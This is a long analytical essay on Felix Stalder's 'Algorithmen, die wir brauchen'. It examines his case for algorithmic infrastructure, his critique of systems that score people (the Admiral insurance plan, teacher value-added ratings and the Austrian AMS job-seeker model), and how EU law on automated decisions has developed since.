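# Felix Stalder's essay "Algorithmen, die wir brauchen" (Algorithms We Need)

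## The essay's origin and its case that society needs algorithms

*Algorithmen, die wir brauchen* ("Algorithms We Need", 2017) is a short political essay by the media theorist Felix Stalder. He discusses the automated systems that companies and public authorities use to rank, price, sort and steer, and considers which of them a democratic society should want. Stalder defends algorithms in general because he thinks a complex society cannot do without them and a politics of emancipation will have to use them. He is much more critical of the algorithms that judge people. Many of these are poorly made, and even those that work well serve goals that somebody has set.

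Stalder is professor of digital culture at the Zurich University of the Arts, where he has taught since 2003. He finished his doctorate in Toronto in 2001 and then, according to his website, joined the Surveillance Project in the sociology department of Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. David Lyon, whose term "social sorting" appears in the essay's first paragraph, was in the same department. From 1998 to 2023, Stalder moderated nettime, an email list where critics of internet culture have met since 1995. In April 2015, he and his co-moderator Ted Byfield announced the end of nettime as a kind of joke. Stalder (2015) explained their reasoning with Hannah Arendt's line that power arises where people act together, not where they grow stronger as individuals. He emphasizes that contrast in the last part of the essay.

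Most of the essay's background comes from Stalder's book *Kultur der Digitalität* (2016), published in English as *The Digital Condition*. In it, Stalder describes three features of culture under digital conditions: people make new things out of existing cultural material, they depend on communities to settle what those things mean, and automated procedures do the first sorting of masses of data that nobody could survey unaided. He calls this last feature algorithmicity. Someone who searches the web, for example, sees a page of results and never the billions of documents behind it, and so judges only what a machine has already selected. Stalder thinks nobody could see anything in so much data without this sorting, but he is uneasy about it. He writes that many self-learning algorithms are black boxes, which people can probe by experiment but whose results they cannot reconstruct logically,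 even afterwards.

### From a talk to a position paper

The essay began as a talk in Berlin on 3 December 2016, at a one-day conference of the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to the German party Die Linke. The programme, the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *Unboxing. Algorithms, Data and Democracy* (2016), gives a fair idea of what the German left was then discussing about algorithms. Panels covered discrimination, predictive policing, smart cities and opinion-making, and another discussed whether algorithms need an inspection system like the one for cars. The writer Evgeny Morozov closed the day with a lecture on left-wing responses to what the organisers called "the smart attack of neoliberalism".

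The organisers had announced Stalder's talk as "Algorithms that we want", or "Algorithmen, die wir wollen" in the German programme, *Unboxing. Algorithmen, Daten und Demokratie* (2016). By the time he put his manuscript online, the title had changed to *Algorithms we need*. In it, he told his audience that he had written the talk in German and decided at the last minute to give it in English, using a translation that was 85 per cent machine output and 15 per cent his own corrections. The foundation then published the German text as number 1/2017 of its series *Standpunkte*, and it also appeared on netzpolitik.org, a German digital rights news site.

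The change of title matters a little because saying that society needs algorithms is a claim about necessity, which evidence could support or undermine, while saying which algorithms people want is a political position. Stalder does both in the essay and does not always say when he moves from one to the other. Near the end, for example, he again writes about algorithms "wie wir sie wollen" (as we want them).

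The talk and the printed essay make the same argument in the same order. For print, Stalder added a passage on energy, transport and the sharing of finite resources, along with footnotes, one of which weakens his argument. The talk is blunter in places. In Berlin, Stalder called dependence on search engines the "price" of open publishing, whereas in print he writes that an open medium like the internet needs search engines to be usable.

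### The debate he was answering

At the end of 2015, nine experts published an appeal in German titled "Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur" (digital democracy instead of data dictatorship). They warned that society was heading straight for its own automation and for the remote control of its citizens by algorithms. They feared the combination of big data with "nudging", which steers people's choices through how those choices are presented, and they saw first signs of it in China and Singapore. They attached a ten-point plan for protecting civil rights while still using the opportunities.

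AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decision-making, took a more cautious position in its manifesto. It declared that such decision-making is never neutral and that its creators are responsible for the results. It argued that democratic societies have a duty to make the processes intelligible, through a mix of technology, regulation and supervisory bodies, and must decide how much of their freedom to hand over. Lorenz Matzat of AlgorithmWatch sat on the discrimination panel at the Berlin conference.

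Stalder also dismisses the criticism of algorithms in the feuilleton, the culture section of German newspapers, as "fundamentalist". He does so in half a sentence and names no article or author, so a reader cannot check whether he is being fair. A public radio debate that he posted on his site in April 2015 may indicate the tone he had in mind. Its announcement asked whether people had long been wriggling like flies in the net of the corporations, or whether such warnings were merely dull cultural pessimism.

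Stalder shares AlgorithmWatch's view that these systems are never neutral and the appeal's worry about paternalism, though his essay mentions neither the appeal nor the manifesto. Unlike the alarmed side of the debate, he starts from the position that the expansion of algorithmic systems is not a process that anyone can or should "stop". He writes that critics would do better to work out which systems to accept.

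Stalder opens with three assumptions. The first is that society needs algorithms as part of an infrastructure that lets it handle its own complexity well enough to meet its real problems. The second is that many algorithms are badly made, above all those that shape everyday social life by sorting people into categories and treating them accordingly. Here he relies largely on the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The third is that fixing these flaws would leave the other half of the problem untouched, which is the programme, or political content, of these systems. Stalder holds that technology is never autonomous, even when people call it "intelligent" or "self-learning", because companies and administrations build it into their own strategies.

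### What counts as an algorithm

All three assumptions depend on an unusually broad use of the word "algorithm". Stalder uses it for socio-technical systems and institutional processes in which longer or shorter parts of a chain of decisions run automatically, not just for computer code. An insurer's algorithm, in this sense, includes the formula, the data the insurer feeds into it, the department that decides whom to score, and the rule that turns a score into a premium. Stalder often uses the clearer term "algorithmic system" for all this.

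Lawyers and computer scientists usually define algorithms much more narrowly than Stalder does. Martini (2019), in a legal paper on the challenge that algorithms pose, defines them as step-by-step instructions for solving a (mathematical) problem. He notes that they are older than the digital age and confines himself to those written for computers. Stalder's broader definition lets a critic ask not only whether the instructions are correct, but also who ordered them, what happens to a person with a bad score, and whether anyone has the power to overrule the result. That is a large gain for a political essay, because most of what people resent about automated decisions lies outside the code.

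But the wide definition already contains part of the conclusion. If an algorithm includes the institution by definition, then no algorithm can be independent of institutions, whatever anyone discovers about machines. The definition cannot settle whether the people who run such systems really keep control of the goals, and that is the claim worth testing.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an algorithm. Stalder's examples of algorithms going wrong include standardised school tests, publication indices in science and spreadsheets that employees fill in backwards from the figure their boss wants. Few readers would call any of these an algorithm. They are cases of rule by numbers, which is much older than computers, and Stalder himself says that the old problems of trusting numbers are coming back. So it is sometimes unclear whether automation or quantification is at fault in his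 examples. The difference affects the remedy, because doing the sums by hand would not make it any fairer for a school to sack teachers over test scores.

In 2020, the media scholar Florian Sprenger objected more generally to "algorithm" becoming the dominant category of analysis. The word has been common in everyday speech for only about twenty years, and he connects its spread with search engines, Facebook and the models teachers use to explain algorithms. The sociologist Anna Jobin had noticed a similar inflation of the term in *Was herauskommt, weiss niemand so genau* ("Nobody quite knows what comes out"). She observed that some people hold algorithms responsible for much of daily life, while others reply that algorithms have always existed and that the word is just a fashionable label for computer technology. She found both positions understandable but insufficient.

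The objection applies more to Stalder's vocabulary than to his analysis. Stalder avoids the mistake that the word "algorithm" most invites, which is to treat a piece of code as the thing that holds power. But he does so by stretching the word to cover databases, sensors, business models and office routines, so it no longer helps anyone tell these apart. Someone who wants to change a system needs to know whether the trouble lies in the data, the formula, the contract with the supplier or the instructions to staff. AlgorithmWatch's term, "automated decision-making", would have served Stalder's purpose about as well, since it names an activity that people organise. The breadth of his term makes a real difference to only one part of his analysis, the claim that society needs algorithms.

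### Why getting rid of them would free nobody

Stalder first attributes the spread of algorithmic systems to far more and better data and to improved methods. People do more and more inside digital systems that record them, they carry sensors in phones and fitness bracelets, and homes and cities are getting more sensors too. Methods have improved because of heavy spending on university, military and private research and the computing power of data centres. Developers, he says, now routinely "evolve" models by testing millions of different algorithms on large sets of images. As a result, machines can do things that until recently only humans seemed able to do, such as making sense of pictures and texts, and nobody knows where the boundary between human and machine abilities will end up.

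Stalder's remaining reason is that social life increasingly takes place in digital surroundings, where everything is already code and data, just like an algorithm's input and output. A machine acting in a street must first turn the street into data and then turn its results back into movement. Online, neither step is needed, so algorithms can operate especially well and without anyone noticing.

Stalder also claims that the legal distinctions between personal and anonymised data, and between data and metadata (the records about a message, such as its sender and time), are becoming void. He argues that large anonymised collections are easier to trace back to individuals, that companies can sort people into very fine groups without identifying anyone, and that metadata often reveals more than content because it is standardised. These points show that the distinctions protect people less than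 legislators had hoped, but not that they protect nobody.

After describing the spread of algorithms, Stalder argues that society needs them, but his first argument is weak. He says it is pointless to ask whether society needs algorithms, because they are already here and no criticism or law will make them go away. But something can be permanent without being needed. Particular systems are also easier to remove than this suggests. A few paragraphs later, he describes an insurer's scoring scheme that collapsed within a day of its announcement. His second argument is stronger. He says that abolishing all algorithms would be undesirable anyway, and he gives two examples.

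One is the search engine. On an open network anyone can publish without an editor's permission, so readers have to sift the material after it appears, and there is far too much to sift by hand. Removing automated search would hardly liberate people, because the web would still be open in principle, but they could find only what they already knew about or what somebody with a large audience pointed out to them. Stalder adds that people need such tools to gain more complex knowledge of the world in real time, so that they can handle the tasks they face together.

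This is a good argument for automated search. Whether it also supports existing search engines depends on how "algorithm" is defined. In the narrow sense, society needs some method of ranking pages. But Stalder's wide sense also includes the company, its advertising business and its secrecy, and the example gives no reason to think society needs those.

The other example is electricity. Grid operators must constantly balance supply and consumption. With a few large power stations, they can adjust output to follow demand. With many small, sustainable sources, both supply and demand fluctuate, and Stalder concludes that only intelligent, self-regulating networks can keep them balanced. He makes this part of a wider argument about justice. Because society depends on growth but has finite resources, he argues, anyone who doesn't want to reserve the good life for a few needs better energy supply,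 transport and resource management, which can succeed "only" on the basis of smart infrastructure. In his view, progressives who reject it are retreating into an illusory world of reactionary simplification.

That "only" depends on taking growth and rising complexity as given. A critic of growth would answer that a society could also choose to use less, travel less and produce more of what it needs nearby, and would then have less to coordinate. Such a simplification need not be reactionary, and Stalder does not discuss it. The objection weakens his general claim more than his example, because even this society would presumably run on sun and wind and still have to balance a fluctuating grid.

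This argument does not justify every device that suppliers sell in its name. A power grid may well need automatic control without needing meters that report on every household. In a footnote on smart meters, the networked electricity meters in private homes, Stalder concedes that the promised efficiency gains have hardly been demonstrated so far. He cites a 2013 cost-benefit study by Ernst & Young for the German economics ministry, which found that household customers would pay more than they got back.

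These examples also differ from the systems that people were angry about in 2016. A grid controller matches flows of current and a search engine ranks documents, but neither decides what a particular person deserves. A reader could accept everything Stalder says about electricity and still think that society doesn't need software that scores job applicants. He seems to see this, since he later calls the coordination of machines relatively uncomplicated as long as they carry out instructions that users have knowingly given. He also says, immediately after making his case for algorithms, that many of them are badly made, especially those meant to organise people.

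## Four faults in systems that judge people, and the legal remedy

Stalder introduces badly made algorithms with a case that was a month old when he spoke in Berlin. In early November 2016 Admiral, which he describes as Britain's third-largest car insurer, announced that it would search the Facebook profiles of new drivers, who had no driving record, for signs of character. Arranging to meet friends at an exact time, rather than just "tonight", would suggest that a driver was punctual and therefore safe. Glenday (2016) reported in *Facebook stamps out Admiral's plan to analyse user data* that lists and proper English would also help, while exclamation marks and frequent use of "always" or "never" would count against a user.

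The scheme, called firstcarquote, was voluntary and promised savings of up to £350 a year. Few drivers would have saved that much. According to Finextra, Admiral's own website offered between 5 and 15 per cent off, so only someone with a quote above £2,300 could have saved £350. Stalder thinks "voluntary" means little here, because many young drivers cannot afford to turn down a discount offered in exchange for their data.

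Facebook refused to allow this use of its data earlier than Stalder says. He describes a refusal within 24 hours of a public outcry, but Killock (2016), in *Facebook is right to sink Admiral's app*, dates it to the evening before the launch. Facebook relied on a clause in its platform rules that forbids companies from using its data to make decisions about eligibility. Borrell (2016), in *Facebook blocks plan to discount car insurance based on social media posts*, reported that Admiral then prepared a simpler version, which gave a standard discount to anyone who logged in through Facebook and did not read their posts.

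So a private company's terms of use stopped the scheme without any law or regulator stepping in, but such terms are fragile protection. Killock, who ran the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, pointed to patents suggesting that Facebook might want to make money from its data in much the same way. Two years later, Which?'s *Could your Facebook posts affect your car insurance quotes?* (2018) explained to consumers how insurers use public posts.

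### Why a bad score can still pay

Stalder is most interested in how such a score can misjudge many people and still succeed. The insurer only needs to estimate its risks slightly better than before. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 new drivers will make a claim this year, and a score divides the drivers into two equal groups, with 90 future claimants in the "careful" group and 110 in the "careless" group. The score is right about 520 people, while tossing a coin would be right about 500 on average. Of the 500 drivers marked as careless, 390 will make no claim. But the insurer now knows that the careful group will claim 10 per cent less often than the average, and can use discounts to attract more people like them.

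Stillwell (2016) defended the scheme in *There really is a link between your Facebook posts and your personality*, arguing that insurers already judge new drivers by crude facts such as age and address, so a careful 18-year-old has no way to stand out from the reckless ones. Stillwell and his colleagues at Cambridge had used the "likes" of 60,000 Facebook users to predict how they described their own personalities. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the users' own descriptions, compared with 0.27 for work colleagues' predictions and 0.58 for spouses'.

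This fairly answers anyone who thinks insurers never misjudged people before Facebook, but it doesn't show that the scheme would have worked. The 0.56 measures how well likes predict the answers to a personality questionnaire, and Stillwell gives no figure for how well they predict crashes. Admiral said it had matched its personality assessments to real insurance claims, according to the press release that Open Rights Group's *Facebook is right to stop Admiral insurance from using its data* quotes. Even if it had done this well, a driver who lost the discount would not have known why.

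### How the faults work

Stalder then lists four basic faults of workmanship and credits the list to Cathy O'Neil. He uses "workmanship" to mean how a system measures and judges, which someone could improve without changing its purpose.

Stalder first argues that people overrate numbers. They treat numbers as objective and forget that somebody chose what to count and how, and that each further calculation adds another interpretation. Then they mistake the model for the world. If Facebook classifies a post as cheerful, for example, it takes that as sufficient evidence that the writer is in a good mood. People who trust a model this much tend to apply it to matters it was never built for. Stalder sees a clear example in the risk models behind the 2008 financial crisis.

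Bad proxies make this worse. Nobody can put a child's progress at school into a single figure, so authorities use test results instead. Stalder accepts that people can reasonably debate whether tests measure learning. He objects much more strongly when authorities use results from single schools or classes to rate individual teachers, who may lose their jobs. The more complex the situation, the more a system depends on proxies, and in the end it checks only how close people come to a value fixed in advance, which Stalder describes as a change from a descriptive model to a prescriptive one.

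People who know that a number matters will try to improve it. Search engine optimisers guess how a ranking algorithm works and adapt their clients' pages to it, whether or not readers benefit. In science, where careers depend on publication indices, researchers recycle their own papers and form citation cartels, whose members cite one another to raise their rankings. The numbers then become even worse measures of what they stand for, and Stalder concludes that such systems add chaos to the processes they are supposed to order.

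Institutions often respond by keeping their criteria secret. People who don't know whether or how a system rates them cannot adapt to it, so the score keeps some of its value. But this worsens another fault, the imbalance of power between institution and individual, because the individual can no longer check the institution's work or correct a mistake. Trade secrecy has the same effect.

Stalder doesn't resolve this conflict. O'Neil had suggested a partial solution in *On Being a Data Skeptic* (2013), a short text for the publisher O'Reilly. She argued that a model is harder to game when its proxies are strong. Americans know that they can improve their FICO credit score by paying their bills on time, and hardly anyone would call that cheating, since it is what lenders want. If Admiral had published its criteria, however, drivers would have learned to leave out exclamation marks without driving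 any better. When O'Neil later called for transparency, Inside Higher Ed objected that people who know the proxies can inflate them. This is true of weak proxies, so an institution that has to hide its criteria to protect them should probably question whether they are any good.

### What O'Neil actually wrote

Stalder cites two works by O'Neil in one footnote, and his list matches neither exactly. The O'Reilly text has a list of four items, which O'Neil took from a 2006 essay by Susan Webber for finance professionals: addiction to metrics, reliance on proxies, wrong framing of the problem, and perverse incentives. Stalder keeps the metrics and the proxies, turns the incentives into people adapting their behaviour, and drops the framing. Secrecy is not on the O'Reilly list but is prominent in O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), which identifies three characteristics of the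 most dangerous algorithms: scale, secrecy and the capacity to do harm (Los Angeles Times, 2016).

The missing item, wrong framing, matters because it is hardly a fault of workmanship. O'Neil meant the moment when someone translates a question into a model and decides what will count as progress. She told business readers that "this is often where the politics lie" and advised them to ask who benefits from a badly chosen measure of success. In a passage from her later book, quoted in Schrag's *Review of Weapons of Math Destruction*, she calls choices about which data to use "fundamentally moral". Stalder presents her as a critic of workmanship and then goes beyond her to the political content of these systems, but she had already addressed some of that content herself.

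In the O'Reilly text, O'Neil also used the financial crisis differently from Stalder, as an example of bad proxies. Rating agencies had no records of defaults for new kinds of risky mortgages, so their modellers used the records of better mortgages. She added that this was not an innocent error, because the same people were earning large bonuses. In her account, the crisis involved less naive faith in numbers than Stalder's version suggests.

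### Rating teachers by test scores

Stalder's claim about teachers is the easiest of his examples to test. He told his Berlin audience that results for schools with a few hundred pupils, or for classes of fewer than 30, become "meaningless and close to random". He connected this with PISA, the OECD's international comparison of school systems, but PISA tests only samples of 15-year-olds and doesn't rate individual teachers. The ratings that led to teachers losing their jobs came mostly from American state tests. School districts entered the results into "value-added" models, which estimate how much a teacher has raised pupils' scores from one year to the next.

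A simple formula shows how much chance there is in such a rating:

Reliability = T² / (T² + E²/n)

Here T is the true spread between teachers (or schools), E is the variation between pupils that has nothing to do with the teacher, and n is the number of pupils. Reliability runs from 0, where the differences between ratings are pure chance, to 1, where they are all real. For example, if T is 0.15 and E is 0.8, both in standard deviations of pupils' test scores, then for a class of 25, T² is 0.0225 and E²/n is 0.0256, which gives a reliability of about 0.47. More than half of the variation between ratings then comes from which pupils a teacher happened to get. Combining three such classes would raise reliability to about 0.73, and a school of 400 pupils would reach about 0.93.

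Considering sampling noise alone, Stalder is much closer to the truth about classes than about schools. Even for classes, "close to random" is too strong under these assumptions, though a number that is half luck is still a poor basis for dismissing someone. The formula also makes the ratings look more reliable than they are, because it ignores errors that don't average out with more pupils. For example, a school's result can be very precise and still mostly reflect parents' income.

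Real ratings may be noisier than those in the illustration. O'Neil reported in the O'Reilly text that when teachers received two scores for the same subject in the same year, from different classes, the scores correlated at only 24 per cent. The formula gives about 47 per cent for classes of 25. A correlation of 24 per cent would require true differences between teachers of about 0.09 instead of 0.15, or other sources of error.

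Even so, researchers have found that these scores contain real information. The economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff found in 2014 that American pupils whose teachers had high value-added scores were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults, though other economists disputed their method. In the same year, the American Statistical Association noted that in most studies teachers account for only 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in pupils' test scores. The two findings are compatible because a score can be informative about large groups and still be a poor basis for judging one person, as with Admiral's drivers.

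School districts also had other evidence. O'Neil's main example was Washington, D.C., and a researcher at Mathematica, the firm that built the city's model, objected that she had exaggerated. The score made up half of a teacher's rating at first and 35 per cent later, only about a fifth of teachers received one, and observers also visited classrooms. The researcher also rejected O'Neil's description of the model as a secret black box, since Mathematica had published five technical reports on it. The reports are a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but they are less help to a teacher who wants to check her own score.

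American judges have cared about that difference when ruling on teacher ratings. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Florida rate teachers partly by the results of pupils they had never taught, because the policy had a rational purpose even if it was unfair. In 2016 a New York judge set aside as arbitrary the rating of Sheri Lederman, a primary school teacher whose growth score had fallen from 14 to 1 out of 20 in a year. In Houston, a private company calculated the scores with a secret formula. A federal judge ruled in 2017 that the teachers could take their case to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the results. The school district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. None of these judges banned test scores, but the New York and Houston cases support Stalder's view that a weak proxy does the most damage when nobody can challenge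 it.

### What Stalder asks of the law

Stalder expects little from appeals to developers' ethics or from industry self-regulation. He wants legislators to adapt the law, particularly anti-discrimination law, so that workers and consumers can find out whether an automated system has discriminated against them and, if it has, claim damages. In his passage on proxies, he also asks for compensation where someone has breached a duty of care in making an algorithmic decision. This demand is broader, since it would cover a teacher who was scored carelessly but not discriminated against.

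He argues on economic grounds that victims will bear the whole cost of discrimination unless it becomes more expensive for those who practise it. This fits the Admiral case well. An insurer can profit from a score that wrongs many customers as long as those wrongs cost it nothing, and having to pay damages would reduce that profit.

Stalder does not ask companies to publish their code or call for a supervisory authority. Not requiring publication is sensible, since few people could tell from a formula why they had paid more. The lack of an authority is harder to defend, because discrimination usually becomes visible only when somebody compares many cases, and a person with a bad score sees only their own. Someone with the power to inspect the system would have to compare the cases.

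Stalder follows the sociologist Oscar Gandy in using "discrimination" for automated sorting in general, but in law it means unequal treatment on particular grounds, such as sex or ethnic origin. A driver who pays more for using exclamation marks has no claim under anti-discrimination law unless the habit is a proxy for a protected characteristic.

### The law at the end of 2026

Stalder doesn't mention the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union had already adopted when he spoke and which has applied since May 2018. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The article allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but even then people can usually demand that a human review the case. Under Article 15, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

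For years it was unclear how well these rights protected people against credit agencies. *(Un)berechenbar?* (Mohabbat Kar, Thapa and Parycek, 2018) describes how activists in the OpenSchufa project tried to reconstruct the score of SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, from the outside. SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied a number and the bank decided. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges considered the whole process from the data to the refusal of credit, much as Stalder does when he counts the institution as part of the algorithm.

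The Court went further in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If an agency claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to an authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to information. For purely automated decisions, the ruling provides much of the transparency that Stalder found lacking. But people still learn only about their own case, which may not reveal discrimination.

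Article 86 of the AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation. The right also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of a system, as long as the Act classes the system as high-risk. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance, but not those for pricing car insurance, so the right would not apply to a car insurer like Admiral in the EU.

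The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), of 8 July 2026, has since given providers of high-risk systems more time to comply with part of the Act. For the uses just named, the new deadline is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay is that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow. The postponed rules include those on data quality and accuracy, the Act's main answer to bad workmanship.

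The right to an explanation belongs to a different chapter, and the law firm Steptoe notes that dates the amendment does not address are unchanged. The right therefore seems to have applied since August 2026. But it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and companies may well dispute what they must explain before the rules for such systems apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite side. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that Brussels has only given itself more time.

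Stalder's demand for damages has had less success. People can claim compensation under the GDPR if a breach of it has harmed them, and EU law also requires effective remedies for discrimination on protected grounds. In both cases the claimant first needs evidence. The Court of Justice decided in 2012 that a rejected job applicant, Galina Meister, had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a court could take the employer's silence into account.

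The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A new directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone.

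## Who sets the goals of a system

Even a perfect law on damages would leave Stalder only half satisfied, because it would not change what a system is for. Stalder does not number the steps of his argument, but there are five:

1. Tools are never neutral. They carry the values of the people who develop and use them, or of those who commission or fund the work.
2. A "self-learning" system learns only in a very narrow sense. By trial and error, it finds the "best" way from a point A to a point B.
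3. People fix A, B and the meaning of "best" before the search begins.
4. Anyone who asks only for better-made algorithms is therefore asking for the programme built into them to work better.
5. So criticism has to start with the programme, and so does anyone who wants to build something different.

Most of this rests on the claim about points A and B. Stalder considers setting them the real political act, and he argues that talk of intelligent machines hides the fact that somebody has set them. In print, he attributes such talk partly to enthusiasm for technology and partly to strategy, because a goal is hard to criticise when nobody seems to have chosen it. In Berlin, he had also blamed incompetence, which he thought often accompanied the enthusiasm.

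Stalder's example is Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Someone who asked Siri how to "jailbreak" an iPhone, which means removing Apple's built-in restrictions, got answers such as "I don't think that's a good idea". Stalder says one can take this as advice or as a threat. He thinks Siri will always be Apple's assistant first, however clever it becomes, because Apple has set the limits within which it can act.

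This is an easy case for Stalder because declining one particular question takes no learning, and an Apple employee can write the reply in advance. The example shows that a company can keep control of its product where it wants to, but it involves only one company and is poor evidence about systems whose behaviour comes from training. Stalder lists developers, users, clients and research funders among the people whose values end up in a tool. These groups may well want different things, and he does not explain whose values prevail.

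### The same predictions in a different order

An invented example, not Stalder's, shows how much a ranking depends on the meaning of "best". A platform must rank three posts. It has predicted how likely a user is to click on each, and a panel of readers has scored each post's public value from 0 to 1.

| Post | Predicted clicks | Public value | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
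| 2 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

If the platform ranks the posts by clicks alone, the order is 1, 2, 3, and if it gives clicks and public value equal weight, the order is reversed. The predictions are equally accurate in both cases. An engineer might improve the click model so that the figure for post 1 drops from 0.30 to a more accurate 0.28, but post 1 would still come first in a ranking by clicks.

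If public value has the weight w and clicks have the weight 1 − w, the three posts score 0.3 − 0.1w, 0.2 + 0.5w and 0.1 + 0.8w. The order reverses to 3, 2, 1 once w is greater than one third, well before the weights are equal. The platform cannot determine from data, however much it has, whether w should be zero, a third or a half.

Equal weights are not neutral either. The click figures are close together and the value scores are far apart, so under equal weights the result depends almost entirely on public value. Someone also has to define public value, which raises the problem with proxies again.

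Stalder rightly distinguishes improving a system from changing its goal, but he overstates the point when he says that people who demand better algorithms are basically just asking for the same programme to work better. A driver whom an insurer has wrongly marked as careless gains from a more accurate score even if the insurer's aim stays the same. Better work can even end a programme, because an insurer that properly tests whether exclamation marks predict crashes may find that they don't and drop the idea.

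### What Stalder means by neoliberal

Stalder also says that the way these systems define problems and solutions "almost always" matches a neoliberal view of the world, by which he means three things.

According to "Algorithmen, die wir brauchen", designers individualise society. They trace everything back to single people, define them by how they differ from others, and plan for what each person can do more or less alone to improve their own situation, whatever happens to anyone else. They also make these individuals compete through rankings, where each person's position depends on everyone else's. Finally, they replace the collective with the aggregate. A trade union is a collective because its members know they belong together and can decide things as a group, whereas "careful drivers under 25" is an aggregate that an insurer puts together from data, largely without the drivers' knowledge.

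Stalder thinks aggregates come about in two ways. Either people expect order to emerge spontaneously, as the economist Friedrich von Hayek did for the market and society, or someone constructs it behind their backs in closed data centres, where only a few can see it.

These two are an odd pair. In a 1945 essay, Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that no central office could collect it. Prices let people adjust to one another without anyone surveying the whole. A company that records what millions of people do and sorts them by a secret formula looks more like Hayek's central office than his market. Stalder could reply that the difference matters little to the people concerned, who decide nothing together in either case. That is true, but people also decide nothing together in many states that nobody would call neoliberal.

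Stalder says "almost always" without counting cases, and his examples fit the claim unevenly. Publication indices fit well because they score individual researchers and rank them against each other. Admiral's scheme fits fairly well, since it would have sorted drivers by character into groups they knew little about. Siri's refusal does not fit at all, because Apple doesn't use it to rank anyone or replace a collective, and if anything uses it to protect itself from competition. So the example Stalder uses to explain points A and B shows a company guarding its control over a product, which companies did long before neoliberalism.

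### A job centre that scored the unemployed

A publicly owned system that is not run for profit is a better test. From 2016, the Austrian public employment service, the AMS, developed a statistical model to estimate unemployed people's chances of finding work. The AMS planned to make the model compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021, according to a 2023 ruling by Austria's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, *Ro 2021/04/0010*).

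The AMS algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work. A person's group determined which support measures and funds were open to them, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. Doris Allhutter, Astrid Mager and colleagues studied the system's technical and policy documents in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020). People were in the high group if their estimated chance of working for 90 days in the next seven months was at least 66 per cent, and in the low group if their estimated chance of working for 180 days in the next two years was below 25 per cent. The AMS wanted to concentrate its more expensive help on the medium group. It reasoned that people with high chances would probably find work anyway, and that courses for people with low chances brought too little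 return.

Allhutter, Mager and colleagues found that in the published version of the model, being a woman, being over 50 or having a health impairment lowered a person's estimated chances. Caring for relatives or children lowered them too, but only for women. The researchers argued that social values and goals had shaped the model's design along with technical constraints, so it was not a neutral description of how employers behave. They saw the model as part of a politics of austerity, in which job centres have to become more efficient.

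A woman whose lower estimate moved her from the high group to the middle would have got more support, while one moved from the middle group to the low would have got less. The effect on support depended on the rule that linked scores to it, which is a good example of what Stalder calls a programme. With the same model, the AMS could have offered its best courses to the people with the worst chances. Under the rule it chose, a more accurate model would have excluded those people from the courses more reliably.

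The AMS also used forecasts for a purpose they do not suit well. Herder, Maschewski and Nosthoff (2021), in *Futures of Critique in the Digital Age*, recall Hannah Arendt's objection that scientific predictions in politics describe only what will probably happen if people do not intervene. A job centre is meant to intervene, and if it offers people less because their forecast is bad, the forecast may come true partly for that reason.

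The court case was about data protection, not the system's goals. The Austrian data protection authority ruled against the system in August 2020, and the Federal Administrative Court overturned its decision. In December 2023, two weeks after the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) set that judgment aside and sent the case back. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court again decided for the AMS on 1 September 2025. It found that the advisers had kept the power to decide. According to PPC Land, they interviewed every job seeker before assessing their chances, were trained for the task and could correct the model's figure. But the AMS had already had to delete all the system's data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS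 on Algorithm* calls the project "definitively dead".

The ruling settles who made the decision about each person, which is the relevant issue under data protection law. Stalder asks who chose the rule behind those decisions. An adviser could move someone from the low group to the middle one, but could not change the division into three groups or the rule that the middle group got the expensive courses.

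The case supports his diagnosis up to a point. The AMS treated unemployment largely as a property of individuals, each with their own probability, although the model also took account of the regional labour market. It formed groups whose members could not act as a group. Competition is harder to find, because nobody published a ranking of the unemployed, though they did compete indirectly for a limited budget. The AMS is a public body, which shows that a system like this doesn't need a private owner who profits from it.

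However, states were assessing poor people individually long before neoliberalism. Nineteenth-century poor relief distinguished the deserving from the undeserving, and any welfare office with a fixed budget has to decide who gets a place on a course. If assessing individuals and grouping them from above is enough to make a system neoliberal, most of modern administration is neoliberal and the word explains very little. The AMS algorithm was distinctive because of the decision to spend money where the expected return was highest, and "austerity" describes that decision more exactly than "neoliberal" does. Stalder's advice to look for the goal first works well here, but his name for the goal is too broad.

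### The dispute over autonomy

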